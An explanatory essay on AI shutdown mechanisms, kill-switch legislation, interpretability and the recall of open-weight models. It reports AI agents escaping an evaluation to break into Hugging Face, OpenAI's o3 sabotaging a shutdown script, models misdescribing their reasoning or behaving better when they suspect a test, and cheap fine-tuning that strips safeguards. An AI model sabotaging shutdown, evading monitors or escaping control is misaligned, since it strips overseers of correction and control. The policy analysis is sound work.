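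Under this plan, the developer would build the brake, the electricity company would control it, and the data centre would have a backup. The regulator would decide who needs a brake but would not have one itself. Microsoft develops AI, deploys it and rents out data centres, so it would have several sets of duties, and it would presumably find a licence easier to obtain than a small rival would. Smith told GeekWire that a licensing regime open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards". He wrote that few AI systems in 2023 had the sort of control that would call for a brake, but that Congress shouldn't use this as an excuse for delay.

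The comparison with lifts and circuit breakers makes the task look easier than it is. When the rope on Otis's lift went slack, a spring pushed catches into the rails without anyone having to decide anything. A household circuit breaker trips by itself when the current is too high. In both devices, detecting the fault and stopping the machine are practically the same event. No single quantity rises when an AI that runs a power grid goes wrong. If it cuts off a district, that may be a malfunction or the right way to save the rest of the network. Smith's plan requires the brake to detect unintended consequences, which is much harder than switching something off, but contains almost nothing about how to do so.

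Smith's section on brakes doesn't say what would take over if the system controlling an electricity grid switched itself off. Unlike a lift that has stopped between floors, the grid might then be unsafe. The electricity company would need a simpler automatic system, or staff who still knew how to run the grid by hand. His requirement for regular tests would at least reveal whether the company had either.

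### From the power grid to the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing in law to Smith's proposal. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the systems with a stop button or something similar, so that they halt "in a safe state". High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The safe-state requirement addresses, at least on paper, the problem Smith left out. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties.

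The Commission also has a slower option. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to make a company recall a general-purpose model or stop offering it in the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Because this power covers what companies sell, it is poorly suited to a research model that its developer never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the July 2026 break-ins.

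In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety brakes for the most expensive AI models, rather than for AI used in infrastructure. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them in high-risk settings. His objection somewhat favours Smith's version. The law California adopted in its place in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

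Congress took up the idea after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of frontier models to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" them in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Throttling could be useful where a sudden stop would itself do damage. Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut models down. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) describes a power to order companies to shut down a model when it puts human life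 or the economy at risk.

Smith had let companies decide when to use the brake, while this bill would give that decision to a government department. That would help if a company knew its model was dangerous but preferred to keep it running. It would have made little difference during the July attack, because not even OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so officials would not have known to order the company to stop them. The bill was still pending in the House in early September 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

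### OpenAI's 35-second brake

Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 to ask about the incident. OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", Reuters reported. It also said it would monitor its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. (The Next Web dates the reply 2 September, but Casar (2026) gives 31 August.) Casar called the response insufficient, chiefly because OpenAI had not released the logs of its agents' actions.

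By November the shutdown system existed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work its models do across its research infrastructure and can stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the sequence:

1. Control Room keeps track of research jobs, including training runs, evaluations and data processing.
2. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
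3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses.

The process takes at most 35 seconds from the order to stop. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a cache that stores recent permissions so the software doesn't have to look them up every time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service recovers. Engineers call this failing closed, and Otis's brake worked on the same principle.

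This resembles the fourth part of Smith's plan, which sensibly put a brake in the computing infrastructure rather than the application. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. It is harder for a model to interfere with a check outside its own workspace, although the July agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

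Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services have separate arrangements. The brake stops only the model's output, so it does not undo what an agent has already done, such as starting a program on somebody else's server or passing on a stolen password.

### Eleven days and 35 seconds

OpenAI measures the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. If Control Room had been in place in July 2026 and everything else had gone the same way, the agents would still have been at large for eleven days before the alert that exposed them. Thirty-five seconds is about 1/27,000 of that time, so an instantaneous brake would have made almost no difference.

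The brake could have helped after the alert, when OpenAI needed another ten days to shut down the last copy of the research model's family. A central list of every job, with a way to refuse them all, ought to cut most of that time to minutes.

According to Casar's letter, the agents first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and a second security alert, on 5 July, followed the one on 27 June. The evaluations continued after both alerts, so detection was not the only thing missing. Even a brake that took a day to work would have been fast enough on 27 June if the people on call had decided to use it.

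OpenAI has since also tried to shorten the earlier stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. Previously, a test carried on unless somebody objected. The new rule would not have helped on 27 June if staff had looked at the alert and cleared it, and they did roughly that.

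A group of agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions, an average of more than 70 every half hour. But the agents took most of 13 hours to gain wide administrator-level access there, so an alert after half an hour, followed by a prompt decision and a stop within 35 seconds, would probably have ended the attack near its beginning.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, so OpenAI will be under some pressure to spend less on it. Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He wrote that, as of 2 September, no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the reported disconnections.

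## Andreessen Horowitz, 2023: the claim that AI models are no longer opaque

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords, in effect, that people could now look inside an AI model and see why it behaves as it does. Being able to do so would make it much easier to notice a fault in time. The venture capital firm invests in AI companies but does not train frontier models itself. It had money at stake in the rules for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. That December it led a large investment in Mistral, a French company that publishes such models.

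The claim was false when the firm made it. It is still false, although researchers have learned a good deal since.

### One sentence, three audiences

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was examining how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would develop over the next one to three years. Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence, so committee members could not ask follow-up questions on the spot.

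Andreessen Horowitz wrote that supporters of AI safety guidelines often call AI models a "black box" because people cannot see the logic behind their conclusions, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". It did not say which advancements it meant. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes the sentence in full. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it.

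The claim supported Andreessen Horowitz's case against restricting open models. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm argued that academics depend on these models because they cannot afford to develop their own, and that overbearing regulation could hand the West's lead to China. Publishing a model looks like a safety measure if anyone who downloads it can see why it behaves as it does, but it may spread an undetected fault if nobody can.

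A letter to President Biden, which the firm made public on 3 November 2023, used the same wording. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. McNamara (2023), another signatory, wrote in *Open Source AI* that the letter objected to the broad definitions in Biden's new executive order on AI, which he thought would stifle open models.

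A month later Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, gave the Senate a slightly bolder version, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that recent advances "have now solved this problem". The statement was for an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer set up because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but only under certain conditions.

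It is unclear whether the Lords or Biden received the sentence first. The UK Parliament's *Large language models* page gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for evidence, which would put the Lords first, but *If Anyone Builds It* puts Biden first. Either way, the firm seems to have adapted a text written for Americans, since it told the British Parliament that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

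### Having the numbers without the explanation

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually say what each line is for. Training sets a language model's parameters automatically and doesn't record what any of them does. When a user sends a message, the model combines the parameters with the words of the message in a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results researchers call *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can look at every parameter and activation and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

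IBM's *What is black box AI?* distinguishes models that developers keep secret on purpose, often to protect intellectual property, from models that become opaque as a by-product of training. Publishing a model's parameters ends the secrecy but not the opacity that comes from training.

A very small network makes the difference easier to see. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and computes:

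output = max(0, *x* + *y*) − 2 × max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

Anyone reading this formula has complete access to the network, but few people will see at once what it does. Trying all four combinations shows that the output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. It works like a light with a switch at each end of the stairs, which is on when the switches are in different positions. This explanation lets people predict the output without doing the sum. They could find it by trying every input because there are only four, but nobody can try every message that a person might send to a chatbot.

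The same thing happened with a real model. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots often said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made this mistake, and although anyone could download all eight billion of its parameters, having them didn't explain why it got the answer wrong. Transluce, a research lab, had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When Llama compared the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were associated with the attacks of 11 September, with dates or with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, Llama gave the right answer.

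Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, according to If Anyone Builds It. He also remarked that the same fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

Access to a model's parameters and activations is still useful to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that it lets them test the model with stronger attacks, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what happens. Andreessen Horowitz could truthfully have made this argument for open models. Casado instead argued from ordinary open-source software, where "thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line". That is a good reason to publish code, but a model's parameters have no lines to check in this way.

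### What researchers could explain in 2023

In 2023 the best explanations of how models work covered very small models or small parts of larger ones. In 2022, researchers had worked out how 26 components of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, together select "Mary" to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

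Anthropic's October 2023 result was the most promising. Neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*. Anthropic separated the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 *features*, patterns that mostly corresponded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. But the model it studied had only one layer, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 96.

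Andreessen Horowitz may have had this advance in mind, but if the firm met the committee's deadline, it wrote the sentence before Anthropic published the result. Chris Olah, who founded the field's best-known research programme, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) that in mid-2023 he would have named superposition as the main open problem, and he listed the next five open problems.

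Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". By June 2024 two of the people behind the claim, Casado and Carmack, had admitted it was false. Casado did so when pressed. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

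In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) partly blamed Anthropic, whose announcements he thought oversold its interpretability research and gave governments the wrong idea. A commenter replied that Anthropic had been clear that the problem was far from solved, and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. The commenter's argument is stronger. Enthusiastic announcements might explain the firm's optimism, but the firm itself chose the word "resolved" and could have checked with many researchers.

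The firm described the problem as the logic behind a model's conclusions, so its claim can't be read more charitably as meaning only that open models are not secret. The last part of the sentence doesn't follow either. Understanding a fault does not repair it, and people who download an open-weight model can retrain it to behave differently, which is one reason the same inquiry asked companies whether they could withdraw an unsafe model.

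The two admissions suggest carelessness more than deceit, so the firm was probably not in contempt, but it was still supposed to correct its evidence once it knew of the mistake. The Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, more than five months after Casado's admission (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). According to the book, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have contacted either government to correct the record.

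### Features and circuits

The main method of 2024 was the *sparse autoencoder*, which Anthropic had used on its one-layer model. It works as follows.

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one point inside it.
2. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild each set of activations from a small number of features, chosen from a list of thousands or millions.
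3. They look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.
4. They turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label would lead them to expect.

In May 2024 Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. When researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far enough, the model said that it was the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature's label was right. The autoencoder accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations at one point in the model. Its largest version had 34 million features, but about two-thirds of them were never active in a sample of ten million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic said that finding all the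 features this way would take far more computing power than training the model had taken.

In June 2024 OpenAI measured the gap another way, by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the information the autoencoder missed had contributed a lot to GPT-4's performance.

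A feature shows that a model is representing something, such as Texas, but not how the model uses that representation. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how features affect one another as a model produces an answer, and tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, its output changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

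The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and a person could need hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

One of its findings is that Claude can answer correctly and then wrongly describe how it got the answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the answer and separately worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

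Also in March 2025, Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler tool, a *probe*, which is a classifier trained directly on a model's activations to detect one thing. The gap was widest on requests unlike those in the probes' training data, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. The result supports Casper's complaint, made ten months earlier, that Anthropic was presenting hand-picked examples without showing that the method beat simpler ones. That January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, had surveyed what the field still could not do.

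### Turning activity into text

Researchers then began to seek less than a full explanation. Nanda described his team's change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose responses often mentioned a suspected test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggested that the suspicion partly accounted for its good test results, and the researchers learned this without explaining most of what happens inside the model.

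Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In December 2025 researchers published *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Someone can give an oracle the activations from the middle of a conversation and ask, for instance, whether the original model is hiding anything. To check the answers, researchers train a secret into a model, such as a word it must never say, and see whether the oracle can identify it.

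In 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a method for turning Claude's internal activations into text. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild it. Here the compressed form is a written description, and the test measures how well the activations can be rebuilt from it alone. The test is incomplete because a description can contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still include a false sentence.

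Both tools translate what is active in the model at a given moment, but neither gives a percentage of the model explained. The translator is itself a large network that nobody fully understands, and its sentences can be fluent even when they are inaccurate. A feature's label at least comes with a list of passages that a person can read.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that for decades people had thought it impossible to understand what was happening inside these models. He set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027, a more modest aim than explaining everything a model does.

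A monitor that turned a model's activity into text could help with the problem OpenAI had in July 2026, when nobody recognised what its agents were doing. It could report that a model seemed to be planning to cheat, even if no one could say how the plan arose. But it would not make the logic behind a model's conclusions transparent. In December 2026, an investor could truthfully tell Parliament that researchers can often get useful hints about what a model is representing, and can sometimes trace how it reached a short answer.

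### What the Lords committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not accept that anyone had resolved the problem. In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), it called the models "very complex and poorly understood" and wrote that it is not always possible to trace how a model gets from a particular input to a particular output. The committee cites Andreessen Horowitz's evidence on other subjects, but its passages on opacity don't discuss the firm's claim.

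Members were most concerned about opacity where a failure could do serious damage. If a model connected to the water or electricity supply suddenly failed, they wrote, the fault could be extremely difficult to fix because nobody can see how the model works. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told them that the aviation industry designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly. Engineers found the bug behind the UK's 2014 air traffic control failure within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe this sort of analysis was possible yet for language models, and wanted it to be a research priority.

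The committee also thought it highly likely that interpretability would improve to some extent within three years. That period ends in a few weeks, and interpretability has improved to some extent.

The committee's policy recommendations gave Andreessen Horowitz much of what it wanted. Members thought banning highly capable open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and they opposed extensive new legislation aimed only at language models. They asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy, and quoted the firm's warning about a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies. But they asked the government's AI Safety Institute to review how far it is safe to publish the parameters of some models, a question the firm had treated as settled when it claimed that AI models were no longer opaque.

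## Meta and Microsoft, 2023: whether an unsafe model can be recalled

While the Lords committee was considering open models, its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. Neither witness told her that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot take back one that other people have downloaded.

### The question and the replies

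The exchange took place at the inquiry's ninth evidence session, on 14 November 2023. Rob Sherman, a vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer, appeared for Meta, which was publishing the parameters (or *weights*) of its Llama language models. Owen Larter, a director of public policy, appeared for Microsoft, which ran chatbots on its own servers but also offered Llama 2 to its cloud customers.

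A few minutes earlier, the Bishop of Leeds had quoted Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, as saying that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch" and that an open one may not. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Sherman conceded that open models bring "additional challenges" and need careful thought before release. He wanted people to name specific risks and work out how to reduce them, which might mean not releasing a model at all.

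Stowell then asked whether the companies could stop an unsafe model from spreading further "or recall it, like any product recall", and whether this was possible now. Sherman said, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used." He said the main thing was to think about safety before release, and that companies building products on a model then have work to do. Meta had published a guide advising them to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and filter its output. Sherman also mentioned acceptable use policies, the law and the terms of the model's licence.

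Stowell was short of time, so she asked Larter whether he had anything "really exciting" and different to add. She proposed to move on if he didn't, and he replied, "Please."

PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* accused both men of dodging the question. That is harsh on Larter, whom the chair had practically invited to skip it. The accusation is fairer to Sherman, although his first sentence was the beginning of a correct answer. The full answer to Stowell's question was that Meta could withdraw a chatbot it ran itself but not Llama. Everything Sherman went on to list was either something Meta does before release or something other people do afterwards.

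The answer would have mattered later in the session, when the two companies disagreed about regulation. Larter wanted the most capable future models to need a licence, with thorough testing before release and security against theft, and doubted that companies should publish such models. Sherman said only large companies could cope with licensing. He preferred rules under which developers assess their own models and document the results, so that a regulator can check them later. Checking later works for products that a regulator can order off the market. If the regulator finds a bad assessment a year after a company has published a model's weights, it can punish the company, but the model will still be in circulation.

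### What a recall would involve

People who use a *hosted* model send messages to a company's servers and get replies back, but they never have the model itself. An open-weight model is one or more files that anyone can copy. Meta's largest open model of 2026 has 816 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 816 gigabytes and fit on an external hard drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline, and Meta has no way of knowing.

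| Task | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new users | Close access | Delete the official downloads and ask other sites to remove their copies |
| Stop existing users | Refuse their requests or send them to another model | Ask them to delete it |
| Find the users | Look up customer accounts | Mostly impossible, since people can pass copies on |
| Repair the fault | Replace the model for everyone | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |
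| Deal with altered versions | Delete those on the company's servers | Look for copies that people have retrained and renamed |

Withdrawing a hosted model can also disrupt customers who have built software around it, and they may have to test a replacement in a hurry. If somebody has stolen the weights, the company can't recall them any more than if it had published them, which is why Larter's point about security matters.

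Trying to recall an open model could still reduce its use. Very large models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which would probably stop offering a dangerous model if its developer asked. That might cut off most users, but the people who most want a dangerous model are the least likely to be cut off. Ordinary recalls work partly because customers don't want a dangerous product, whereas someone using an AI model to write malicious software may want the fault its developer is trying to remove.

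### Models that companies tried to take back

Companies have often withdrawn hosted models, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. In November 2022, a year before the hearing, Meta put Galactica, a language model for science, on a public website. It took the site down after three days because the model produced convincing nonsense, but left the weights available to researchers.

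In April 2024, five months after Larter's appearance, some Microsoft researchers published the weights of an open model called WizardLM-2, then deleted them soon afterwards, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied the model, and they put it back online. This was lawful because Microsoft had released the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and share. Nobody showed that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, and little seems to have depended on getting it back, but the failed recall was a very direct test of Stowell's question.

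In November 2025 Google removed Gemma, an open model, from a website where people could try it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Developers could still use the model through another Google service, and copies already downloaded kept working.

AI companies have recalled models by switching off their own copies, but no company is known to have recovered every copy of a model whose weights it had published.

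### What LeCun told the Senate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended open release before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, a week after Dally and Smith testified to another committee. He argued that openness was itself a means of control, because outsiders would find a model's faults and help repair them, but he didn't claim that Meta could recall a model. He said that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2023). He limited this to the basic technology, as opposed to the products that companies build on it, and said that not every model should be open.

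Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety team, or any developer's, could know whether releasing a system was a good idea. LeCun said that for Llama 2, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, a separate group had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and hackers had tested it at a security conference. "We fine-tuned them so that whatever was bad was fixed," he said. Meta also offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses.

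This claim, that Llama 2 was correctable, was too strong. Tests can find only the faults that testers look for. More importantly, Meta had fixed its own copy, and anyone who downloaded the model could undo those fixes.

LeCun's account of the first Llama model also omitted the leak of its weights. He said Meta had kept the model for researchers and academics and had vetted the people who could download it. But about a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but the model kept spreading. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak that June, three months before LeCun testified. Senators who heard only his account would have thought that Meta's restrictions had worked.

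Two months later, Sherman gave the Lords a different account. He said Meta had made the first Llama model open source and that "the community" had then got it to run on a laptop, which had been good for small businesses and researchers. The laptop version is a real achievement, but it is also evidence that a model Meta had meant only for approved researchers was, within weeks, running on computers the company knew nothing about.

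Another exchange at the Senate hearing showed how little a developer may know about how its model is used. Senator James Lankford asked about Meta's dealings with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. LeCun replied that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it to cloud customers outside China, adding, "and so I don't know". Earlier, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also testified, had pointed out that OpenAI could keep Chinese developers off ChatGPT because they had to go through its servers. Ding supported open source for basic infrastructure, but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce the harm from particular powerful models.

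A licence does not let a company recall a model after releasing its weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. This broke Meta's acceptable use policy, as Meta said, but Meta could not take the model away from them.

LeCun also expected the language models of 2023 to give way to systems that plan their answers to satisfy a set of constraints. He said these would be "more controllable, more secure, more useful, smarter". He thought this would probably take a decade, so it is too early to judge his prediction. If such a system were open, however, anyone with a copy could presumably remove the constraints.

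### How easily people can remove safeguards

A model acquires most of its knowledge from the huge quantity of text in its early training. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes its responses but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can remove most of the refusals by training the model a little more, on examples in which it complies with such requests.

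Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed on 31 October 2023 that fine-tuning could remove Llama 2's safeguards, six weeks after LeCun's testimony and two weeks before Sherman's. Using one graphics processor and less than $200, they got the largest chat version to refuse only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. The model remained about as capable as before. Sherman recommended fine-tuning to the Lords as a way to make a model safer, which it can be, but he didn't mention that it can also remove safeguards.

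By July 2024 researchers needed about 30 minutes on a single processor to do the same to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of hosted models too. Also in October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Unlike a company that has released a model's weights, OpenAI could inspect the examples that customers submit, block an altered model or close the service.

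Some protections last longer. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported that they had removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject, because it had little knowledge to recover. It could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, and the experiment tested only small models. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is also necessary for good programming.

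### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open models have a serious argument, most of which doesn't depend on whether a model can be recalled. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, pointed out that the internet and cloud computing run on open-source software such as Linux. He argued that publishing models lets outsiders find vulnerabilities and lets businesses and academics use systems they could never afford to build. He also told the senators that people would eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and that it would be too dangerous for one company to own them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a House committee that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*.

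The Linux example only partly supports this argument. It has the same weakness as Casado's comparison, because a model has no lines of code to correct. In addition, nearly everyone who runs Linux wants its flaws corrected, while some users of a model will prefer the uncorrected version.

LeCun's best evidence was that people had been publishing language models for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". This was broadly true of serious harm, although in July 2023 security researchers had found criminals selling WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that was reportedly built on an open model. The record showed that the models of 2020 to 2023 were fairly safe to publish, but it is weak evidence for publishing their successors, which can do much more and cannot be recalled once published.

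Recall also has a disadvantage that Stowell's question left out. A developer that can withdraw a model for safety can also withdraw it for commercial reasons, and the customer has no say. Many users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. A hospital that has tested and relies on one version of a model may reasonably want a copy that nobody can change or take away.

Closed models are not necessarily safer either. The agents that broke into Delangue's company in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI was able to shut them down, though slowly, because they ran on its computers. With an open model, OpenAI would have had to find whoever was running the agents and persuade them to stop.

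Computer Weekly reported that the Lords committee's report weighed wider access and competition against the possibility that open models would spread uncontrollably. Stowell later urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. She evidently didn't think the difficulty of recalling open models was reason enough to limit them.

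### Meta's change of position and the open models of 2026

Sherman told the Lords that Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had already kept a speech-generating model closed. But its main language models were open. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

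By 2026 Meta was withholding the weights of its best models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it introduced what it calls its most capable models, offering them through its own service (Meta 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Three days later it published the weights of an older model, Muse Spark 1.2. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Larter had recommended a similar approach in 2023. Wang's mention of performance suggests that safety was not the only reason, and a company with a leading model also has an obvious commercial reason to withhold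 its weights.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations" and said the company had given the model extra safety training for that reason. The announcement reported strong safeguards but did not say whether they survive retraining. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) described official tools for training the model further. Most people will use such tools for ordinary purposes, like teaching the model a company's programming style.

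Other companies have moved towards openness. Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a programming model of similar size. Its licence is fairly generous but not open-source, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Open weights do give customers that control, which reduces Amazon's control over Ergo.

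LeCun's record of harmless releases is less reassuring given what these models can do. The scores below are from Amazon's own software engineering test, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 40.8 |
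| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 28.1 |

Amazon chose and ran the test, and Ergo does less well on several others. Still, because programming and hacking draw on many of the same skills, an open model that can beat the previous generation of closed models at programming may soon be able to do some of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

A developer can reduce the risk by running a model on its own servers for some months before publishing its weights, so that users find more of its faults while it can still be recalled. Meta did roughly this with Muse Spark 1.2, but when it published the weights, it said the full evaluation report would be available "soon". By the time anyone can find a serious problem in that report, people will already have downloaded the model.

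## OpenAI in Brussels, 2022: the claim that a general-purpose model is not high-risk by itself

In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper on the EU's draft AI Act as it tried to keep its models out of the Act's strictest category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the language model it was then selling to developers, though it added that people could put the model's capabilities to high-risk uses.

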